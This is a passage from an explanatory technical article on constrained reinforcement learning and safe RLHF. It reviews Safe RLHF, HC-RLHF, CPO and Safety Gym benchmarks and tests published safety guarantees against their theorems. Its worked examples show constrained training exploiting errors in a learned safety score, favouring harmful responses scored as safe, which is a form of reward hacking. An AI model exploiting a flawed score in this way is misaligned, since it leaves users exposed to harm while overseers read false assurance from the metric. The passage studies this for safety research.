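If Slater's condition holds, there is also no duality gap, and the only maximiser at the optimal multiplier must be the constrained solution. A fixed penalty with the right weight therefore solves the problem over all policies, unlike in the example with cos x and sin x. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the fact that exp((r + λg)/β) is the product of exp(r/β) and exp(λg/β). This lets a developer align the model first for reward and then for safety, and the paper proves that the ideal result is the same as aligning for both at once.

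### From policies to network weights

A developer can't set the probability of each response directly. Different network weights can produce the same policy, which is harmless. But if the network can't represent π_λ, several different policies may approximate it equally well.

In the two-arm problem with a uniform reference, β = 1 and a cost limit of 0.5, the optimal multiplier is 1 and the ideal policy is p = 0.5. Suppose the network can represent only p = 0.2 and p = 0.8. The optimal multiplier is still 1, and both policies have the same divergence from the ideal one, so they tie. One satisfies the limit, but the other exceeds it with a cost of 0.8.

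The KL term does limit how bad such a policy can be. If a network's Lagrangian is within δ of the maximum over all policies, its average divergence from π_λ is at most δ/β. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation by the divergence, then gives

difference in average safety score ≤ √(δ / 2β)

for scores between 0 and 1. In the example δ is 0.19, so the bound is 0.31, and the actual difference is 0.3. This result covers every network that comes close to the maximum, including the final one. But δ contains both the approximation error and the training error, and a small β makes the bound weak. With β = 0.1, even a δ of 0.01 allows a difference of 0.22.

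### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to combine RLHF with constrained reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers then trained a cost model on both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The labels set the threshold at zero, so harmful responses should have positive costs and harmless ones negative costs.

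"Safe RLHF" first writes the constraint as a cost of at most 0 for every response to every prompt. Because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce this, the paper replaces it with a limit on the average cost, shifted by an adjustable margin d. This limit is much weaker. Costs can be negative, so with d = 0 a model would satisfy the limit even if half of its responses had a cost of +5 and the other half −5.

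Training updates the language model and the multiplier in turn, using a moving average to estimate the cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a later version for models that also process images, follows a similar procedure and gives the update as

log λ ← log λ + α × λ × (average excess cost),

where α is the step size. The logarithm keeps λ positive, but it also makes a small multiplier slow to recover. With small steps and a constant excess, raising λ from 0.01 to 1 takes about 100 times as many updates as simply adding α times the excess.

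Dai and colleagues offer no theorem about the trained model, so the evidence for their method is experimental. They trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds. From the second round on, researchers attacked the current model to find prompts that still produced harmful responses, and added those prompts to the data. On a separate set of evaluation prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

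It matters that people did this labelling, because the cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds was too inaccurate to establish a harm rate of 2.45%. It classified only 85.83% of responses correctly as safe or unsafe. The crowdworkers were also imperfect, and agreed with one another on 66.53% of safety judgements.

The experiment also tested seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100, and none did as well as the changing multiplier. If the optimization had ranged over all policies, some fixed weight would have been optimal. The grid, whose middle values were 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, may have missed that weight, or a changing weight may help a network during training.

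### Finding the multiplier before training

The formula for π_λ allows a developer to find the multiplier without training the language model at all. The dual function is

D(λ) = β E[log E_ref[exp((r(x, y) + λg(x, y)) / β)]] − λb,

where the outer average runs over prompts and the inner one over the reference model's responses. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, turn this into a method with three steps:

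1. Draw responses from the reference model and score each one for reward and safety.
2. Minimise D(λ) over λ ≥ 0 using these stored scores.
3. Train the language model once, with r + λg as its reward.

For the last step, they use a form of direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. A second variant infers the scores from the probabilities of two other language models, one trained only for helpfulness and one only for safety, so it needs no score models. It did slightly worse, which they attribute mainly to errors in those probabilities.

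They prove that D is convex and has a unique minimiser if Slater's condition holds and the safety scores vary enough between responses to the same prompt. Ordinary gradient steps then approach the optimal multiplier quickly. The theorem about the resulting policy applies to the ideal policy π_λ, not to the network from step 3.

The experiment tested that network. The constraint required the average safety score to exceed the reference model's by a stated margin. Huang and colleagues scored 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, computed multipliers for eight margins and trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each. Four of the results were:

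| Required margin | Multiplier | Measured margin (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 1.2 | 0.50 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 3.5 | 0.90 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 5.4 | 2.0 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

The whole interval lay above the requirement only for margins of 1.2 and 3.5. For the strictest requirement, the whole interval fell just short, and the other five requirements lay inside their intervals. This is good agreement for a multiplier chosen before training, though it isn't strict feasibility. The experiment used the same score model for training and measurement, so it couldn't detect errors in the score.

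The number of responses per prompt mattered more than the number of prompts. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the estimated multiplier was too high, especially for large margins. So many responses are needed because D contains an exponential. At the experiment's β of 0.1, a response whose combined score is 0.5 higher gets 148 times the weight, so the estimate may depend on a few of the highest-scoring responses.

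Each training run took about 15 hours on one graphics processor. Huang and colleagues estimate that their method takes at least 25% less time to run than methods that keep updating the multiplier.

### A safety test on the learned cost

HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, is a Seldonian algorithm, so it tests the finished model on held-out prompts before returning it. To make the model more likely to pass, training applies the constraint to a pessimistic estimate of the cost:

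average cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ τ,

where τ is the limit and K depends on the confidence level and the sample sizes.

The theorem gives the Seldonian guarantee for the single model that the algorithm returns if the sample mean is normally distributed and the deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. But the printed algorithm compares the upper confidence bound on the average cost with 0 instead of τ, so the theorem holds only for τ = 0 unless the developer subtracts τ from every cost before the test.

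A more serious problem is that meeting the cost limit may not mean a model is safe. HC-RLHF drops the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used and trains its cost model on comparisons alone. Adding 5 to the cost of every response raises the average cost by 5 but leaves all the predicted comparisons unchanged. The comparisons therefore can't determine which cost separates harmful from harmless responses, and a model can pass at τ = 0 without being safe in any ordinary sense. Huang and colleagues avoid this by using margins, which subtract the reference model's score and so cancel the shift. But a margin guarantees only an improvement over the reference model, which may not be enough if that model is very unsafe.

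In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model over the limit. If the trials were independent, this would put the failure probability below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the guaranteed maximum of 10%. But the trials used resampled data, so they may not have been independent. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

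Another experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five limits, using a 3-billion-parameter model and one trial per limit. Both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. GPT-4 also compared the two models' responses to 100 new prompts and rated HC-RLHF's response less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29. This is modest evidence of an improvement, but it does not depend on the learned cost.

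### Newer guarantees

Several newer papers try to prove more about the training process. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) bounds the lost reward and the constraint violation of a method that uses direct preference optimisation. It leaves policies represented by network weights to future work, because they can make the problem non-convex.

*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) includes policy parameters in its analysis. One term in its bound on lost reward is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of updates, so halving that term takes 16 times as many updates. Other terms account for estimation errors. The bound applies to the average over all the models in the training run, so it doesn't cover the final model on its own.

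Developers deploy the final model, so *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) aims for a guarantee about the last iterate. Its algorithm adds look-ahead steps to the policy and multiplier updates to counter oscillation, as OPG-PD does for CMDPs.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) trades off reward against cost while the language model generates a response, without changing the model's weights. This is plausible because, in the formula for π_λ, the ideal policy only reweights the reference model's responses. The paper also mentions RAD, another 2026 method, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. That could rule out a model whose many very safe responses offset a few terrible ones.

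### When the safety score is wrong

All of these methods constrain a learned score, and better optimisation can't correct errors in that score. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the reference model gives each equally often. Let β = 1 and require an average safety score of at least 0.9.

| Response | Reward | Safety score | Reference model | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 | 33.3% | 24.2% |
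| Unsafe | 1 | 0 | 33.3% | 10.0% |
| Unsafe, but scored as safe | 1 | 1 | 33.3% | 65.8% |

The formula for π_λ gives probabilities proportional to e^λ, e and e^(1 + λ). The average score is 0.9 when e^λ = 9e/(1 + e), which gives λ = 1.88. The policy then satisfies the constraint exactly, with 90% of its responses scored as safe, but only 24% are actually safe, compared with 33% for the reference model.

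Raising the required score barely helps. The policy always gives the wrongly scored response e (about 2.7) times as often as the safe one, because the two have the same score and differ only in reward. Even if the required score were almost 1, at most 27% of responses would be safe.

The safety score is right for 67% of the reference model's responses but only 34% of the trained model's, because training favours responses that combine a high reward with a wrongly high safety score.

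Huang and colleagues prove that if the learned scores have errors of size ε on the reference model's responses, the true safety margin falls short by an amount of order ε, provided the true optimum is feasible under the learned score. The constant multiplying ε can be large. Suppose the reference model gives a safe response with reward 0 in 99.9% of cases and an unsafe one with reward 1 in 0.1%, and the learned score rates both as safe. By the theorem's measure, ε is only 0.045. With β = 0.1, however, the policy multiplies the odds of the unsafe response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and gives it 96% of the time. If the constraint allows true safety to fall by 10 percentage points, the policy misses it by 86 points, or 19 times ε.

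The remedy is to check responses from the trained model. Dai and colleagues did this between training rounds, when crowdworkers labelled the current model's responses and the researchers fitted a new cost model. In the three-response example, one round of labelling could reveal the wrong score. With the score corrected, the optimal policy would actually be safe 90% of the time. The final model's responses still need fresh labels, since each round of training can expose new errors in the cost model.

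### Which prompts the average covers

Even with a perfect score, the constraint limits only the average over a particular collection of prompts. That average changes with the mix of prompts, as it did for the chatbot with English and non-English prompts. Dai and colleagues adjusted the mix of ordinary, safety-related and attack prompts at the start of each round. This is sensible for training, but the resulting average is a poor guide to the harm rate in ordinary use, or for a person who sends only attacks.

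The optimal policy also distributes harm unevenly. Take two responses to the same prompt, one safe with g = 1 and one unsafe with g = 0. If the reward of the unsafe response is higher by Δ, constrained training multiplies its odds against the safe one by

exp((Δ − λ) / β).

With λ = 2 and β = 0.1, this divides the odds by about 22,000 when Δ = 1 but multiplies them by the same factor when Δ = 3. The remaining harm is therefore concentrated in the prompts where the reward model gives unsafe responses the highest scores. If many of these prompts ask for detailed help with something dangerous, low average harm is weak evidence of safety in the cases that worry people most.

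### Conversations and tools

The usual problem treats a complete response as one action that ends the episode. Dai and colleagues say their model works only with single-turn conversations and name longer ones as future work. In a longer conversation, later prompts depend on what the model has already written, so training changes the distribution of prompts as well as the responses. This setting is naturally described as a CMDP whose state is the conversation so far and whose constraint limits the total cost.

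The formula for the optimal policy changes too. Its exponent must include the expected rewards and safety scores of later turns, which the developer has to estimate. Applying D(λ) unchanged to whole conversations would give the wrong answer. Suppose the model has only one possible response, and the user's reply then leads to a total score of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The expected score is 0.5 under every policy, but with β = 0.1, the formula β log E[exp(score/β)] gives 0.93, as if the model could choose the user's reply.

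Tool use adds to the difficulty. A command to delete a folder may be harmless or disastrous, depending on what the folder contains, so a score based only on the text of the command can miss the harm. Tool results also become part of the next prompt, and they may contain text written by strangers, such as a web page. A low rate of harm per action can still mean a high rate per task. If each action has an independent 0.5% chance of causing harm, a task with 100 actions has a 39% chance of causing harm at least once.

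## Published safety claims compared with the theorems

Papers on constrained learning often summarize a theorem in one sentence about safety, which is all that many readers see. Some of these sentences match the evidence, others are true only under conditions they omit, and a few have no supporting theorem or test.

### Claims that leave out their conditions

In the broader-impact statement of their 2020 paper, Chamon and Ribeiro write that models trained under constraints are "guaranteed to behave in the desired way". They add that their framework makes learning usable in critical applications with "little tolerance for failure". In the next sentence they warn that such models "are not necessarily safe or fair".

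Chamon and Ribeiro caution that whoever chooses the constraints can introduce bias, so a model may meet every constraint and still be unfair. They don't mention that a trained model may also fail to meet the constraints. Their theorem on the sample rule supports the conclusion that a solution of that rule will nearly satisfy them, with high probability, given enough data from the distribution the model will face. But the theorem on their practical algorithm bounds only a Lagrangian value and doesn't cover the faster variant they ran. The theorems therefore support the claim for the sample rule, under conditions the claim leaves unstated, but not for the networks they trained.

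One of their experiments also shows how much a guarantee depends on the distribution in the constraint. An ordinary classifier for small images of clothing had a test accuracy of 93.5%, but it got every image wrong once an attacker had altered the pixels slightly. Chamon and Ribeiro limited the loss on altered images. To save time, they altered the training images with a weak attack of five steps, but they tested the classifier against the worst of ten attacks of 50 steps each. The constrained classifier was considerably more robust than the ordinary one. The evidence for this is the test, because a guarantee for images from the weak attack doesn't extend to images from the strong one.

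Paternain and colleagues titled a section of their 2019 paper "There is (almost) no price to pay by parametrizing the policies". The theorem behind this title bounds the loss in the dual value when a network replaces the set of all policies. The bound is proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where ε measures how closely the network can imitate any policy. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the rewards and the multiplier sum are at most 1. To keep the bound within 1% of the possible range of average returns, ε must be at most 0.00005, so the network may misplace no more than 0.0025 percentage points of probability in each state.

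The paper states that a developer can make the error arbitrarily small by adding parameters. This is true only if the network can represent distributions of any shape, which the paper acknowledges most policy networks can't. The paper also states that the error is small only if the network can satisfy the constraints. Under these conditions, which the title omits, the theorems support the paper's claim for the optimal value but not for feasibility.

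### Stopping at any point

*AL-CoLe* makes the more specific claim that "any stopping point" of its training method yields a model "close to optimal". The theorem behind this claim covers only the limit of infinitely many rounds, so it gives no guarantee about the model at round 10 or round 1,000.

The claim fails in the first round of the two-arm problem. Suppose the objective loss is 1 − p, the multiplier starts at 0, and the weight α on the squared violation stays at 1. With the paper's update rule and exact minimisation, the policy's cost is 1 in the first round, 0.75 in the second and 0.625 in the third, while the limit is 0.5. The excess halves every round and falls below 0.01 in the seventh.

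The method works well in this example, and we know when to stop because we can solve each round exactly. For a neural network, the theorem gives no rate we could use to decide when to stop. The paper calls its conditions on the derivatives at the solution less transparent than the others but "typically assumed to hold", and a developer can't check them before finding the solution. The theorem doesn't support the claim about stopping as worded, but under its assumptions it would support a version limited to sufficiently late rounds.

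### Near-satisfaction throughout training

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) introduced the widely used algorithm CPO in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. In the abstract, they claim "guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", but they later drop the "near" and write that the method "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training". Such a guarantee would be valuable for a robot that learns in a factory, where every intermediate policy can hurt people.

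CPO starts each update by running the current policy and recording its rewards and costs. It uses these data to estimate the reward and cost of similar policies. From the policies whose estimated cost is within the limit, it picks the one with the highest estimated reward. The estimates assume that the new policy will visit the same states as the old one, so CPO allows only small changes: the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies may be at most δ. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy then satisfies

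expected cost ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²,

where d is the limit. To get ε_C, compare following the old policy throughout with following the new one for a single step first. ε_C is the largest resulting change in expected future cost, in either direction, from any state.

The permitted excess can be larger than any possible discounted cost. If costs lie between 0 and 1 per step, γ is 0.99, δ is 0.01 and ε_C is 0.1, the bound allows the policy to exceed its limit by 140, although no policy can have a discounted cost above 100. To reduce the permitted excess to 1, the developer would have to make δ about 20,000 times smaller.

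Achiam and colleagues also derive an update with a much stronger guarantee. If the first policy is feasible, all later ones are too, because the update increases the estimated cost by a worst-case allowance for the change in policy. But they expected its steps to be too small in practice, so they developed CPO as an approximation.

The program that Achiam and colleagues ran approximates CPO in turn. It uses linear estimates of the reward and cost and a quadratic estimate of the divergence, all computed from samples. A final check tests the constraint only on those sample estimates. They acknowledge that the program can "take a bad step" and produce an infeasible policy. If no small policy change would then bring the estimated cost within the limit, the program reduces the cost as fast as it can, without regard to reward. The theorem doesn't apply to this recovery step because it assumes an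 update that meets the estimated constraint.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" (CPO) also recommends a safety factor. In most of the paper's experiments, the algorithm constrained the cost plus a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state. With this addition, simulated robots ran in circles without leaving a safe zone for long, and the constrained quantity stayed close to its limit. A primal-dual method sometimes exceeded the limit, by a large amount when a four-legged robot had just learned to run. CPO nearly met the limits even without the safety factor. These tests supported the paper's safety claim for those tasks, but the theorem doesn't extend the claim to other tasks.

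Later papers describe the guarantee in different ways. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024), an application paper, repeats the strong version, crediting CPO with near-satisfaction "throughout all training". *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) more accurately describes CPO as bounding the worst-case violation at each update, though this description does not specify how large the bound is.

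### Costs on Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated robot tasks for measuring whether agents respect constraints while they learn. Joshua Achiam, the lead author of the CPO paper, ran the first large comparison on it with Ray and Amodei, reported in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on 18 tasks in which a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. Each episode has 1,000 steps, and every step with an unsafe interaction adds 1 to the episode's cost. The limit was an average cost of 25 per episode.

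The table compares CPO with two standard unconstrained algorithms, PPO and TRPO, and with versions of both that adjust a multiplier during training. Its entries are averages over all tasks, scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1. The violation is the amount by which cost exceeds the limit at the end of training, and the cost rate is the average cost per step over all of training.

| Algorithm | Reward | Violation | Cost rate |
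|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

These violations can be converted to costs for a task where a Point robot, the simplest type, moves to a series of goals. *OmniSafe* (2023), a later software library and comparison, reports an average cost of about 56 for unconstrained PPO on its version of this task. With that baseline, a violation of 0.593 would mean a cost of about 43 against the limit of 25, while 0.018 would mean 25.6.

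Ray and colleagues conclude that approximation errors seem to keep CPO from fully satisfying the constraints on nearly all tasks, and that the success of the Lagrangian methods "contradicts the result" from 2017. They infer that the new tasks are harder than the old ones. The methods probably also perform differently because of how they set the penalty. A Lagrangian method keeps its multiplier from one update to the next, so if an error leaves the cost above the limit, the multiplier keeps rising until the excess disappears. CPO recalculates its penalty from scratch at every update and can make the same error each time.

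The comparison wasn't a full test of the 2017 system, because Ray and colleagues left out the learned safety factor. They also tuned the algorithms by hand and used only three random seeds per task. The benchmark counts undiscounted costs, while the CPO theorem bounds discounted ones. Still, the claim that CPO nearly satisfies its constraints throughout training is unsupported for the version developers run. The theorem covers a different update and can allow costs far above the limit, and the measured costs were well over it.

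On the six tasks with a four-legged robot, the Lagrangian methods had violations of about 0.02, but their rewards were 0 and 0.054, so those robots stayed within the limit without learning to do much of the task. CPO's violation was 1.065, slightly worse than that of unconstrained PPO.

### Later benchmarks

*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor to Safety Gym, compares implementations of several algorithms, including three each of CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. The costs below are on a scale where 1 appears to be the limit.

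| Task | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 1.75, 3.65, 3.30 | 1.08, 0.78, 0.63 |
| CarGoal1 | 1.63, 2.49, 1.25 | 1.09, 1.04, 0.91 |
| PointButton1 | 1.61, 3.01, 3.25 | 1.29, 0.92, 0.87 |
| PointGoal1 | 1.10, 1.99, 2.05 | 0.91, 0.94, 0.72 |

CPO exceeded the limit in all 12 cases and TRPO-Lagrangian in four. CPO's cost on the same task varied by a factor of up to about two depending on the implementation. The tasks also differ in difficulty, and on CarButton1 TRPO-Lagrangian earned almost no reward with any implementation.

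Other comparisons also favour Lagrangian methods, though they don't show that every method without a learned multiplier fails. In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), PPO-Lagrangian converged to the cost limit on both tasks examined closely. CRPO, which alternates between improving reward and reducing cost, had high violations, but two other constrained methods, P3O and PCPO, stayed within the limit.

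*Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (2024) tested CPO during learning on a control task with a discounted cost limit of 0.01. CPO found a safe policy within 100–150 episodes but was not entirely safe before then. Its final policy was also slower than an unconstrained method's, taking about 80 steps instead of about 50.

The limit of 25 is still in use. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to eight tasks and compares rewards only among methods that meet it. On CarButton, a fixed-multiplier variant of one of the paper's methods either failed to meet the limit or lost nearly all its reward.

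A reported cost at the limit doesn't always show that a policy is safe. Some algorithms in the OmniSafe comparison end an episode once the cost reaches the limit, so their reported cost can be exactly 25.00, whatever the policy would have done next. Even an agent that meets the limit over full episodes may spend 25 of every 1,000 steps in unsafe situations.

### Guarantees for a deployed chatbot

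*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method for training GPT-5, a general-purpose model OpenAI released to the public, on requests that could serve harmless or harmful purposes, such as questions about dangerous chemicals. The model learns to give as much help as it safely can, rather than only choosing between full help and refusal. The paper's conclusion describes this as help "within safety constraints" and claims "similar or stronger safety guarantees" compared with training models to refuse.

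The method rewards helpfulness and penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity. It sets no limit on expected harm, so it is closer to a penalty than to a constraint, and a low average penalty doesn't establish any particular harm rate.

The evidence for the claim comes from controlled experiments and a comparison of GPT-5 with o3, an earlier OpenAI model. GPT-5 was safer on these ambiguous requests, and its remaining failures were less severe. People and automated graders also consistently preferred the new method to refusal training. These results support the claim that the method improved safety, but not the word "guarantees", because comparing two models gives no upper bound on how often either one fails. A developer could get such a bound for a stated set of prompts by testing the finished model on fresh cases.

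### A claim that matches its theorem

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) word their claims more carefully in *SB-TRPO*. They argue that a positive cost limit is wrong for catastrophic failures, because no collision with a person is acceptable. They aim for policies with zero cost, and say in the abstract that their "idealised update" converges to zero cost in finite problems. For the practical version, they claim only local improvements, under a condition on the directions in which reward and cost improve.

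The method of Wagner and colleagues also corrects a weakness of CPO. Suppose an agent can enter a room where one action is dangerous and another is safe and earns a reward. The best policy enters the room and takes the safe action. If the starting policy sometimes takes the dangerous action, CPO can lower the cost fastest by also making the agent enter the room less often. With a cost limit of zero, even the exact version of CPO never makes the agent more likely to enter than it was at the start, so the agent misses much of the reward. Wagner and colleagues require each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the greatest possible cost reduction. The agent can then become less likely to take the dangerous action without entering the room less often.

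The paper proves that the cost of the idealised version converges to the lowest achievable value, which is zero if any policy has zero cost. With a fraction below 1, the reward also converges to the best among the policies with that cost. These results again hold only in the limit, so a policy from any particular round may still have some cost. For the practical version, the paper proves that a sufficiently small step lowers the cost whenever the cost gradient is not zero, but it does not establish how small the step must be. The theorems support the claim in the abstract because it is limited to the objects they cover.

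### The case for conditional theorems and explicit constraints

The problem with the other papers is that they use "guarantee" for a trained model when the theorem covers something else. It would be unfair to dismiss them just because their theorems have conditions, as all theorems in learning theory do. Classical bounds for unconstrained learning also assume that future cases resemble the training data, and they are often vacuous for large networks. A theorem about an idealised algorithm can still lead to a useful real one. CPO's bound explains why updates should be small, and on Safety Gym the resulting algorithm had 41% less excess cost than PPO, with 78% of PPO's reward.

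Explicit constraints can also be worthwhile without a guarantee, because the usual alternative is a fixed penalty that someone has to tune. In the CPO experiments with the four-legged robot, a penalty weight of 1 produced policies with massive constraint costs, and a weight of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn any reward. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero. Finding a suitable penalty weight took seven complete training runs, whereas a constrained method can reach the target in one. In their timing tests, adjusting a multiplier made a run only 5.2% longer on one task and 1.6% longer on another.

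Their argument that explicit limits improve accountability is even stronger. If a company states that at most 1% of answers may be harmful, anyone with suitable data can check whether the model complies, and raising the limit to 2% visibly changes the policy. With a fixed penalty, the company can allow more harm by lowering the penalty's weight, which looks like routine tuning. A statement that a chatbot operates "within safety constraints" would be easier to assess if it included the limit and the measured rate.

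Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that the plain Lagrangian method doesn't converge on their own example with cos x and sin x. It finds the right answer only if the multiplier also responds to changes in the violation, which dampens the oscillation but gives the developer another setting to tune. They concede that a model may satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it in deployment, but reply that models trained with fixed penalties have the same problem. That is a good reason to prefer constraints to penalties, but a constrained model still needs testing on fresh data.
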